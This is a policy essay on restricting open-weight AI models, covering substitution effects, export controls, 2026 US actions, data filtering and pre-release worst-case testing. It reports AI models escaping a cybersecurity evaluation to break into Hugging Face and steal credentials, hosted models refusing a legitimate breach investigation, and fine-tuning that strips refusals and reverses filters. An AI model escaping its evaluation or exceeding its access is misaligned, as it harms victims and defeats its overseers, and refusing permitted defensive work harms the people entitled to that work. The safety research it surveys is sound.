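The nominal reduction is the fall in misuse that would occur if every misuser who lost access to a model stopped. Suppose there are 1,000 misusers and a restriction takes a model away from 400 of them, a nominal reduction of 40%. If 300 of the 400 switch to another model and 100 stop, the effective reduction is 40% × 25%, or 10%.

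The formula assumes that people who switch do as much harm as before. They may do less if the substitute is weaker, or more if the old host had been blocking some of their requests and nobody watches the new model. Allowing for this gives:

Effective reduction in harm = nominal reduction × (1 − share who switch × harm after switching ÷ harm before)

| Harm after switching, compared with before | Effective reduction in harm |
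|---|---|
| Half as much | 40% × (1 − 0.75 × 0.5) = 25% |
| The same | 40% × (1 − 0.75 × 1) = 10% |
| One and a half times as much | 40% × (1 − 0.75 × 1.5) = −5% |

In the last case the restriction increases harm. When three quarters switch, this happens if the harm they do rises by more than a third.

The share of misusers who switch to another model should also be weighted by the harm they do. A bored teenager may give up when a download disappears, while a criminal gang that expects to earn millions will look for another model. If a restriction stops nine teenagers but the gang switches, nine of the ten misusers have stopped, but most of the harm may continue.

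A misuser can switch to another open model only if one is strong enough for his attack. If GLM-5.3 is, an American company hardly affects him by withholding a model of the same strength. There may be nothing to download, however, if he needs a much stronger model. A restriction therefore prevents the most misuse when it covers abilities that no available model yet has, which is why analysts of marginal risk compare a release with what people can already get.

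Uren (2026) thinks this point has already passed for hacking, as he writes in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. He interprets a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as an admission that governments can no longer limit powerful hacking tools to well-meaning users. AISI's figures support a weaker conclusion. If open models trail by four to seven months, withholding the newest weights still delays attackers by about that long, which gives defenders time to fix software.

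### Does restriction push activity out of sight?

Gomes argues that restricting open models without giving people supervised alternatives moves activity from places auditors can partly see to places where they see very little. He supports this with evidence from AI chip controls and from workplaces.

American export controls limit the sale of advanced chips to China. In December 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that it had broken up a network that had used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. The case shows that some buyers will break the law when a restricted product is valuable enough. It doesn't show how many others gave up or made do with weaker chips, so we can't use it to estimate the share who switch. Weights are also harder to contain than chips, because anyone can copy a file almost for free, while a smuggler has to move a chip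 across a border.

The workplace evidence comes from a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner. In it, 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using public AI tools their employer had prohibited. The survey counted organisations, so a company with one disobedient employee counted as much as one where everyone ignored the ban. It also didn't compare use before and after the bans, which may have reduced use considerably. Most well-known public AI tools are hosted services, so an employee who secretly uses one escapes the employer's supervision but not the host's, and stopping a dangerous user depends on the host's supervision.

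Gomes also mentions that Hugging Face had more than two million public models by 2025 and that popular software lets people run small ones at home. This shows that substitutes exist, but not that a restriction made anyone use them. All three kinds of evidence show something similar to the effect he describes, but none of them measures it.

His argument has another problem when the restriction is on weights. Activity can move out of sight only if someone could see it before, and a person running a downloaded model was already out of sight. Someone who cannot download the newest model and uses an older one instead is no less supervised than before and has a weaker tool. The argument is stronger for people who use open models through a supervised cloud service, because some of them may install the model on their own machines if a restriction shuts down that service.

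Gomes expects supervised alternatives, such as subsidised access to monitored cloud services, to keep more people under oversight. He accepts that people who specifically want to avoid it would still leave. They are the people most likely to be planning harm, so the alternatives may do more to preserve beneficial use than to reduce misuse.

An event in June 2026 comes closer to a test of displacement, though it concerned a hosted model. After a government order led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 worldwide, South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026) described an opening for Chinese competitors. That opening doesn't show how many customers left, and the customers were mostly ordinary developers and businesses. To measure displacement among misusers, a host could work with investigators to find out how many of the people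 it bans later use a model that nobody monitors.

### Legal forms of restriction

A government can restrict open weights in several ways, and each works only on people or companies within its reach.

| Form | Whom it can bind | How a foreign model can still reach users |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on release | Developers in the country | The developer publishes it abroad |
| Licensing | Developers in the country, and foreign ones that want to do business there | The developer publishes without a licence |
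| Hosting duties | Cloud companies and download sites in the country | Users run their own copies or use a host abroad |
| Export controls | Suppliers of chips, computing services and hosted models | The developer has other chips, or has already published |

A ban on release is simple to enforce against a domestic company, which has staff, offices and money that a court can reach. A licence is more flexible, because a regulator can approve weak models quickly and require tests of strong ones. Neither does much about a foreign developer that has no business in the country. To keep a foreign model out, a government would have to forbid residents to download it and then find those who did. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask whether a state could implement a ban on open weights, and what a ban would mean for digital sovereignty, roughly a country's control over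 the technology it relies on. For instance, if the United States banned only American releases, countries that train no large models of their own would have to choose between using models hosted by American companies and downloading Chinese ones.

Duties on hosts reach further because they apply to domestic cloud companies wherever a model comes from. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* reports that American officials have considered security requirements and legal liability for US companies that host Chinese models. If the duties are too heavy, the largest hosts may drop the models. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, warned that this would "just drive startups to sketchier providers". Criminals would have even more reason than startups to choose a provider that does few checks on its customers.

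Export controls can cut off all access to a hosted model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one living in the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for all its customers worldwide. The same order would have achieved very little if Anthropic had already published the weights, because no company could have turned off the copies.

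Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only at the right chokepoints. For a foreign developer, one chokepoint is the supply of computing power before training, since a company can't publish a model it couldn't build. KSL's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* reports that by mid-November the US government had issued new rules to restrict remote access to advanced American chips and servers. The rules are meant to stop Chinese developers from renting the chips that earlier rules prevent them from buying. Such controls can be evaded, as the smuggling case shows. They also hinder the training of harmless models as much as dangerous ones, and do nothing about weights that are already public.

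### American policy since August 2026

The US government has considered several of these measures against Chinese open models but has so far avoided a general ban. In July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House favoured bans on particular models, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. Officials also discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a rule barring American cloud companies from doing business with Chinese developers of open models. After objections from Silicon Valley, they set these aside for now and turned to making American models more competitive, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

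On 4 August the White House told leading American AI companies that it would not test Chinese open-weight models under its new safety framework, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The framework came from a June order that set up a voluntary programme for companies to submit their most advanced models for review. Because the programme was voluntary, the exemption did not free Chinese developers from any requirement. It also did not stop CAISI from publishing its assessment of GLM-5.3 six weeks later. A government can test an open model without the developer's permission, but usually only after the model is available to everyone else.

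By mid-October the US government had still not put Chinese developers of open models on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies it names. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) describes a narrower approach that was taking shape, including in Congress, based on procurement bans and support for American open models. Procurement bans keep a model out of government offices but do not stop private companies or criminals from downloading it.

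### Amodei's position and the incumbents objection

In July more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, published a letter urging governments not to ban open weights. The companies acknowledged that open models carry distinct risks, but argued that wide access helps defenders find and fix flaws. Days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of the most prominent advocates of tighter control, replied on his blog. He doubted the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, writing: "It seems at least as likely to me that the opposite will be true."

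Amodei has called for mandatory government safety reviews of both open and closed models. Such a review is a targeted control, since developers could still publish the weights of any model that passed. It would also be stricter than current American policy, which makes review voluntary.

Critics reply that such rules would protect the companies that already lead the market. *The New York Times* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had privately lobbied for limits on Chinese open models, although OpenAI later signed the letter against prohibition. According to The Decoder, executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that the two companies would use national security to secure their market position. *When guardrails go wrong*, an essay from the education company DeepLearning.AI, accuses closed-model companies of lobbying to "hamstring" open competitors. It calls open release an established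 business strategy that governments have no reason to license.

The critics also have commercial interests. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services, and Nvidia sells the chips that run them. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, thought the dispute was mostly about money and market power and that security was secondary. But a company can profit from a true claim, and CAISI's findings on GLM-5.3 don't depend on Anthropic's motives.

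The objection is stronger when it concerns the effect of the rules. Suppose a regulator reviews two equally capable models, one closed and one open, and assesses how likely each is to help an attacker. The closed developer can point to its filters, its monitoring and its power to ban users, but none of these applies to a downloaded copy of the open model. The regulator may therefore reasonably approve the closed model and reject the open one. Only companies that keep their weights closed would then control the most capable models, even though the rule treats both companies alike. Smaller companies could still buy access, but on terms that the leading developers set.

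## What wide access to AI protects and what it leaves undone

Advocates of open weights often talk about price and innovation, but they also make four claims about safety. Neither the developer nor a government can later cut off people who hold the weights, because the model runs on their own machines. Defenders get tools as good as attackers have, so a hospital's security staff can look for the same flaws a criminal would. Outsiders can study a model without its developer's permission by retraining it or measuring what happens inside it. And if many people hold copies, no small group can decide who uses the technology.

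Each claim depends on the developer being unable to take the model back, which also makes misuse of open models hard to stop. Two episodes in 2026 give some idea of the value of this protection. In June, users suddenly lost access to leading models, and in July a company under attack found that leading models would not help it investigate.

### The June 2026 restrictions

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of security partners. Three days later, a US export order barred foreigners from both models, which led Anthropic to switch them off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern and covered even the company's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts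 Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

Two weeks later OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had asked for the limit and approved each participant. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", The Information reported. OpenAI's public announcement, as summarised in MLex's *OpenAI announces 'limited preview' of GPT-5.6 at White House's request* (2026), said only that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government.

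| Model | Restricted from | Customers with access in the meantime | Restriction ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 12 June | None | 1 July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 12 June | None until 26 June, then some approved US organisations | 1 July, still for selected partners |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June, at launch | About 20 companies at first | 9 July |

The two companies were in different legal positions. Anthropic was under an export control order. A White House official denied that OpenAI had needed approval, telling Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted". The official also pointed out that a presidential order of 2 June rules out compulsory licensing of new models. So OpenAI could in principle have refused. It went along because it thought this was the quickest way to a general release, but it objected to the process becoming permanent.

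A report by Amazon researchers prompted the order against Anthropic. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company then gave the same tasks to older and weaker models. Several found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. If so, the order kept very little from attackers. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, although it also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The new filter flags more harmless coding requests than the old one did, so some of the disruption to users continued after access returned.

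Many of the people who lost access were defenders. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter against the order. The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* quotes their complaint that it had "taken the best models away from defenders". Haitham Mengad, who runs a music startup, told Dawn that losing Fable 5 had made him realise the model was "almost like a drug" and had made open models look like a real alternative.

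The day after the order, Zhipu released GLM-5.2 and advertised that any company could download it and run it on its own hardware. Rio de Janeiro's city government then published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese company Sakana promoted a new model as free of export-control risk. Lawfare describes all three announcements as responses to the order. Large models can't be trained that quickly, so the order could only have affected when and how they presented the models.

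It is harder to tell how many customers moved. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55% to 33% between January and June. Most of that period came before the order, and closed models had also been getting more expensive.

Someone with the weights of Fable 5 could have kept using it during the 19 days it was offline. In that sense the first claim is true, and the June order shows that the danger is real even in a democracy and for customers who have done nothing wrong. But if the Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 attack power grids, Anthropic could have used those 19 days to repair the safeguard before anyone exploited the flaw. If the weights had been published, attackers would have kept their access along with everyone else.

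Users of very large open models also have less protection than the claim implies, because most of them rent computing power from a cloud company that can cut them off. But they can move the same model to another cloud company, which Fable 5's customers couldn't do.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 an AI system broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face. It used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, then collected passwords and access keys and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company's staff wanted AI agents to reconstruct what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 events.

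Hugging Face's staff first tried leading hosted models. To analyse the log, they had to submit real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2 on their own servers and did in hours what would usually take days, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The switch also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

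Fortune (2026) reported that the company later identified Anthropic's Opus and Fable as the models that had refused much of the work. Anthropic had tightened Fable 5's filter about two weeks before the breach to satisfy the government, but it is unclear whether the new filter caused any of the refusals.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, concluded that the safeguards had "actually impaired defensive security", according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face was more careful and wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised other companies to install and check a capable model before an attack. Its restraint is more convincing because it benefits when people use open models.

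When the company published its disclosure, it didn't know whose model had attacked it. The attackers were OpenAI's models, which had escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation while running with reduced safeguards. The main one was an internal research model that no outsider could download, so closed weights did not prevent this attack. Open weights did help the company respond to it.

Still, this is one case, and the investigators used GLM-5.2 only after the break-in. They needed a provider that could recognise them as investigators, not a model available to everyone. A scheme for vetting defenders in advance might have met that need.

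### When equal tools favour attackers

Giving attackers and defenders the same model can still change the balance between them. An attacker needs only one working exploit, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a repair, test it and install it on every affected machine. AI speeds up some of these steps much more than others. For example, a hospital that gets a corrected program in a day may still spend weeks checking that it doesn't disable a scanner.

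Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker and a hospital learn of a flaw in the hospital's software on the same day. Without AI, the attacker needs 60 days to build an exploit and the hospital needs 90 to finish the repair. If both use AI, the attacker needs only 2 days, but the hospital still needs 75 because most of the hospital's time goes to testing and installation.

| Who has the model | Exploit ready | Repair finished | Days exposed |
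|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders only | Day 60 | Day 75 | 15 |
| Neither side | Day 60 | Day 90 | 30 |
| Both sides | Day 2 | Day 75 | 73 |
| Attackers only | Day 2 | Day 90 | 88 |

Here wide access raises the hospital's exposure from 30 days to 73. An online service that can repair all its servers in a day would be safe even if both sides had the model. So an open release does the most damage where repair is slow, as in hospitals, factories and power stations, and much less damage where one company can update everything at once.

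The best reply is in the last row, where attackers already have a capable model, whether stolen, jailbroken or downloaded from abroad, and withholding it from the hospital makes matters worse. Which row applies depends on what attackers can already get, so a release that would be harmful in April could be helpful by August. The example also supports giving defenders a model first, because they do best while only they can use it.

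### The July letter

The most prominent argument for access is a letter from technology companies against banning open weights. Park reports in *25 Tech Giants Defend Open-Weight AI. The Two Biggest Didn’t Show* that it appeared on 24 July with about 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Palantir. By 2 August it had 235, according to Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*. OpenAI, Google and Amazon had joined by then, but Anthropic had not.

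Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) makes all four safety claims. Besides the argument about defenders, its signatories say that customers should be able to avoid depending on a single provider and that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". They also describe a small number of closed models as "single points of failure". The June order had just provided an example of this.

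The signatories acknowledge the risks but don't estimate how much harm open release might do or how much it helps defenders. They say the government should respond to "real and demonstrated harms" and avoid premature restrictions. That rule is sensible for harms that someone can notice early and undo, but it works badly for a release that can't be undone, because the weights will have been widely copied by the time the harm is demonstrated.

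Many of the signatories would profit from the policy they recommend. They include chip and cloud companies, whose interests critics had already pointed out, as well as hosts of open models such as Hugging Face and Together AI, developers that publish weights, such as Mistral, and venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz. Signatories that mainly buy AI, such as DoorDash and Spotify, would gain from lower prices. OpenAI and Google also signed, and both publish some open models, although their best ones are closed. The document they signed also defends distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs and helps smaller developers catch up with the leaders.

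These interests are a reason to look for evidence outside the letter. The Hugging Face breach supports the claim about defenders, but for the claim that openness makes models safer by allowing inspection, the signatories rely mostly on a comparison with open-source software.

### Studying the weights

Someone who has a model's weights can repeat a test on exactly the same model a year later, retrain the model to see what changes, and look for the parts responsible for a particular behaviour. Meng and colleagues' experiment on conflicting defences needed this kind of access. A customer of a hosted model sees only its answers, and the company can change the model between tests or close the customer's account.

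The comparison with software is weaker for repairs. A programmer who finds a mistake in open-source code can usually see which line is wrong and correct it, and the project's maintainers can send the correction to users. Nobody can read a model's weights this way. A researcher may discover that a model helps with dangerous requests without knowing how to stop it, and a corrected version doesn't replace the copies people already have. This partly supports Amodei's doubt that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, but it doesn't undermine the case for finding the problems.

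Outsiders also learn less about the more advanced closed models from inspecting open ones. Some findings should carry over, because developers build their models in similar ways, but an auditor who wants to know whether Claude has a particular flaw eventually has to test Claude.

### Political freedom

Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation makes a different argument for access in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, published in the Journal of Democracy. He asks readers to imagine a dissident who uses AI to plan a protest. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read her plans, a government can demand them, and a spy can steal them. She may also have no bank card that the company accepts. With a downloaded model, the plans stay on her laptop.

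His argument conflicts with the case for hosting. Anthropic requires customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days so that it can detect attacks on its safeguards. Records like these help the company catch criminals, but a dissident also has reason to fear them. No change to the filter would help her, because the records would still exist.

Gladstein's evidence comes from his own foundation, which has equipped dozens of prominent activists with AI assistants over the past year. He has seen them build online museums about political prisoners, tools for organising protests and ways to communicate when the internet is down. Gladstein is an advocate who chose these successes as examples, and they don't show how often AI helped or whether the activists could have managed with something else.

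He also admits that models small enough to run on a phone are too weak for the assistants activists need. For now, many activists would have to use an open model on someone else's server and trust its owner instead of OpenAI. The government they oppose can also download the same weights and run them on far more machines to read messages and identify faces in a crowd. The reply is that such governments will build or buy capable AI anyway, so withholding weights mostly deprives their opponents of it. This seems right for a state like China, but less so for a poor dictatorship that couldn't build its own model.

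In democracies, the worry is that the government will control what citizens can use. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that open models help prevent a top-down approach that would let the state interfere with access to information and services. The two June restrictions lend this argument some support, because officials imposed one and negotiated the other within weeks, before they had finished writing any public standard for such decisions.

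### National independence

Under the order of 12 June, a government ministry that had built a service on Fable 5 would also have lost that service overnight, even in an allied country. A country that has downloaded an open model's weights can keep running the model and adapt it to its own languages and laws, as Rio de Janeiro did with Qwen on a smaller scale.

Most of the leading open models are Chinese, however, so a country that uses them to avoid depending on American companies may come to depend on Chinese ones instead. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues warned in *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) that the spread of these models could change which countries rely on which. An essay in Lawfare compares the models to the cheap telephone equipment that Chinese companies supplied to poorer countries twenty years ago. Ethiopia needed years and a second Chinese supplier to recover its bargaining position.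 The weights are almost free, but a country also needs chips, cloud services and technicians to use them, and those may all come from China too.

China could also stop publishing model weights. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe an emerging policy under which companies could publish basic models freely, the state would review the most advanced ones, and the most sensitive would stay in China. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites a Reuters report that by late July the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on foreign access, possibly including a ban on publication. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, an essay CNAS published when Beijing announced draft export controls in October, treated the controls as a possible turn away from openness. Moonshot still released the weights of Kimi K3.1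 Pro in early November.

Export controls can't recall copies of a model that other countries already have. A health service could keep using today's model for years if its work doesn't change much. But a cyber-defence agency would find the same model less useful every month as attackers moved on to better ones. The agency would stay independent only as long as someone abroad kept publishing newer models, unless its own country could train a replacement.

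### Computing power stays concentrated

Training a replacement takes computing power, and so does running a large model for many users. Vili Lehdonvirta and co-authors found that 39 countries hosted a public cloud region, a group of data centres whose computing power a cloud company rents out. Only 30 of those countries had chips suitable for AI, and about 150 other countries had no region. Companies have built many data centres since the count, so more countries may now have regions and AI chips, but a region may belong to a foreign company that answers to the government of its home country.

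A country can have strong AI models and still trail in computing power. Chinese companies publish the strongest open models, yet leading Chinese founders put the country about two years behind the United States in computing power, according to Cheung and Wang, who think Beijing supports open weights partly to make up for this.

Open weights are useful to many more organisations than could build a model themselves, because running a finished model takes far less computing than training it. A university that could never afford to train GLM-5.2 may be able to run it, and one that can't may rent servers from several competing companies. With a closed model, only the developer decides who may use it. The companies behind the July letter also ask the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing, so they aren't claiming that open weights are enough.

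### Who decides about the next model

Downloading a model gives people no say in what its developer builds next or whether it publishes the result. Defenders of open release can reply that people who hold the weights can keep using the old model, alter it or join others in developing it further if the next one is worse for them. The developer may behave better because it knows they can leave. In open-source software, the threat of leaving is credible because volunteers can copy the code and continue without the original authors. A group that copies a language model can adapt it cheaply, but it would need enormous sums to keep up with the leading developers. The threat therefore protects users best when several developers publish strong models and users can switch between them.

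Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, doubts that open models disperse power at all. One reason to share his doubt is that power depends on how many copies of a model someone can run. Suppose a company and a university both have a model that can do a programmer's work. The company has enough chips to run 100,000 copies at once, and the university has enough for 100. Publishing the weights gives the university the equivalent of 100 programmers, but the company still has a thousand times as many.

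A developer or a state can also keep its strongest model secret. Anthropic argues that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army, and that this danger doesn't depend on whether Chinese companies publish other models. The same reasoning applies to an American company that publishes one model and keeps a better one for its own use.

Aguirre's doubt is most convincing where people compete directly, as in war, cyberattacks or financial trading, because the side with the better model and more chips can win even if everyone has access to some AI. In much of ordinary life, people don't need to match the strongest user. A newspaper with an adequate model can keep investigating a company that has a better one, and a clinic can refuse a supplier's new terms if its old model still reads patients' notes well enough.

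## Arrangements between open release and closed access

A developer can publish a model's weights but leave dangerous material out of its training data, or keep the weights private and give some outsiders more access than the public gets. These arrangements are meant to keep some of the protection that wide access offers while making misuse harder. Whether they succeed depends partly on the technology and partly on who decides what other people may use.

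### Safeguards built into the weights

A model trained to refuse dangerous requests still has the dangerous knowledge, so people with the weights can recover it. Developers can filter the training data to try to prevent the model from learning it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without material related to biological weapons.

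Their filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for words on a list, such as "pathogen". About 92% of documents had too few of these words to raise concern and went straight into the training data. A small language model, which the team trained partly on examples labelled by experts, could then judge the rest. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training. For most of the training, though, the team skipped the second stage and discarded everything the word list caught, because they would rather lose harmless biology than miss something dangerous.

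O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned with multiple-choice questions on harmless biology, used as a proxy for dangerous biology. The original test was easy to game, since picking the longest answer was right 46% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. The team therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and built a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance, while their scores in other subjects stayed about the same.

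The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training on about 300 million tokens, or fragments of text, more than ten times as much as models whose safeguards were added after the main training. The best of those later safeguards was circuit breaking, a form of tamper-resistant training that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes dangerous text. It quickly stopped working even when the team trained the model further on ordinary encyclopedia articles. This is a serious weakness because honest users often adapt open models and could remove the safeguard by accident.

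A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. Circuit breaking helped with this, so the two safeguards work better together, but no combination held up in every test. O'Brien and colleagues think this gap may matter less than it seems, since a person who can already look up the information needs the model less.

Results from 2026 suggest that filtering training data gives weaker protection than it had seemed to. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that biologists use to predict, for example, how a mutation changes a protein. The filtered models did worse on viral proteins and about as well on others, and the effect grew with model size. But further training on the removed data restored almost all of the lost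 performance, using only about $80 of computing even for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 for someone with a suitable dataset.

That proviso may be the main protection. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the harmless questions and documents they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to produce, and that a collection of dangerous material could be harder to assemble. If so, filtering protects best where the missing knowledge is scarce and takes an expert to recognise. Nobody has measured how good such a collection would have to be.

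In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the unwanted text and also trained the model against it during the main training. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much further training to match an unfiltered model on medical text as one trained with filtering alone. If that further training cost $100 after filtering alone, a twentyfold increase would raise it to only $2,000. Even if the result holds for dangerous subjects and larger models, the extra cost would deter a hobbyist much more than a state.

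Filtering is also less promising for some subjects than others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that it seems to limit harmful abilities better when developers remove a broad field of knowledge than when they target a narrow behaviour. Hacking skill is hard to filter out because much of it is ordinary programming. Partial filtering may achieve little even in biology. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biological data when it trained its open model gpt-oss, but the model did about as well on biology tests as a similar one trained on all the data.

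Researchers test safeguards against different attacks and score them differently, so it is hard to say which is best. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a common set of tests to make them comparable. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists the choice of training data as an unsolved problem, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for more work on resistance to tampering.

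Data filtering interferes with wide access less than any other arrangement, because everyone can still download the model and nobody can take it back. But it makes the model less useful to honest users who need the missing knowledge. A vaccine laboratory gets a worse assistant, and a security team like Hugging Face's might depend in an emergency on an open model that has too little knowledge of attacks. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) acknowledges that filters are hard to get right when the same knowledge serves good and bad purposes, but still considers them safer than relying on safeguards added later. It also suggests filtering out text about how researchers test and monitor AI systems. This would extend the method from misuse to loss of control, because a model without that knowledge might be less able to deceive its overseers.

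### Testing the worst case before release

People will change an open model after release, no matter how its developer trained it. A test of the published version is therefore a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do with the model. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers made the most dangerous versions they could and tested those.

According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could train the model to reach what the company calls High capability in biology, chemistry or hacking. In biology, this means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI also wanted to know whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology.

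Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had skilled staff and millions of dollars for computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They trained one version to stop refusing unsafe requests, and its refusals fell close to zero. They then trained others to be as capable as possible in biology or in hacking, and compared them with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already rated below High.

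The altered model beat o3 on one of OpenAI's own four biology tests, by a single point, and did worse on the other three. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run further tests, on which the altered model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's open R1 model. It did worse than o3 at hacking, and none of the models completed an attack on a simulated network without hints. An internal safety group at OpenAI reviewed the results and concluded that the altered model had not reached High, and the company released the original.

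This method can serve both sides of the dispute because it gives a developer a reason to publish as well as a reason to hold back. But its result is only a lower limit on the danger, because an attacker may have better data or tools than the testers. Wallace and colleagues list both among their study's limitations. Tools also improve after the test, while the published file stays in circulation. In *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) recommend studying how such improvements add to a model's abilities over time before anyone makes an irreversible decision such as publishing weights.

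Wallace and colleagues gave the extra training to their own model, gpt-oss, but not to the rival open models they compared it with. The comparison therefore probably erred on the side of caution, overstating how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had.

A bigger problem arises when every developer reasons in the same way, because small increases in risk add up. Suppose a company may publish any model that scores no more than 4 points above the best open model on a test of dangerous abilities. After five such releases, the best open model could score 20 points higher than at the start. Wallace and colleagues warn of this accumulation and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. An absolute limit stops the increase, though a developer who respects it may withhold a model only for a less careful competitor to publish an equally capable one.

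*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, criticizes OpenAI for testing gpt-oss in 2025 under its own rules and without external oversight, and DeepSeek and Alibaba for publishing similar models within weeks without presenting comparable tests. Anthropic did test an altered version of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, but Anthropic is a competitor of Zhipu and ran the test after anyone could download the model.

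OpenAI's tests used its best training methods and assumed a budget that few universities or small companies have. If a law required every open developer to run such tests at its own expense, only large companies might be able to publish strong models. A public body that ran the tests for small developers would avoid this and also provide the missing outside judgement.

### Tiered release and who judges the evidence

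Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose that developers should open a model only as far as they can show that doing so is safe. They expect most models to stay freely available. For a model that exceeds a danger threshold but would be valuable to science, they suggest letting only verified researchers download it. Others could use a sandbox, a controlled system where they can work with the model without downloading it. Some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier.

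The lack of common thresholds has led to inconsistent decisions. In 2025 Anthropic put extra protections on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons. Özcan and colleagues point out that an open model DeepSeek updated the same month did better than Opus 4 on general tests. General tests don't measure help with weapons, so the open model may have been less dangerous, but nobody outside the companies could check.

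Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to set the thresholds. A developer could present a safety case, which is a structured argument that links precise claims about a model to the evidence for them. The institute would then judge it with help from specialists. They base this on the Scientific Advisory Board of the organisation that enforces the chemical weapons ban, which regularly assesses whether new science affects the treaty. Alternatively, the institutes could work with intelligence agencies, which have classified information about real threats. Outsiders would then find it harder to challenge the verdict because they could not see all the evidence.

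Experts may also disagree about what the evidence means. Özcan and colleagues compare reports on AI and biological weapons from the US National Academies and the research organisation RAND. Both organisations found that creating a biological threat still took substantial expertise. But the Academies looked mainly at specialised design tools and saw little immediate danger, while RAND looked at general language models and warned that they were approaching expert level. Someone deciding whether to release a model openly might therefore approve it after reading the Academies' report but refuse after reading RAND's.

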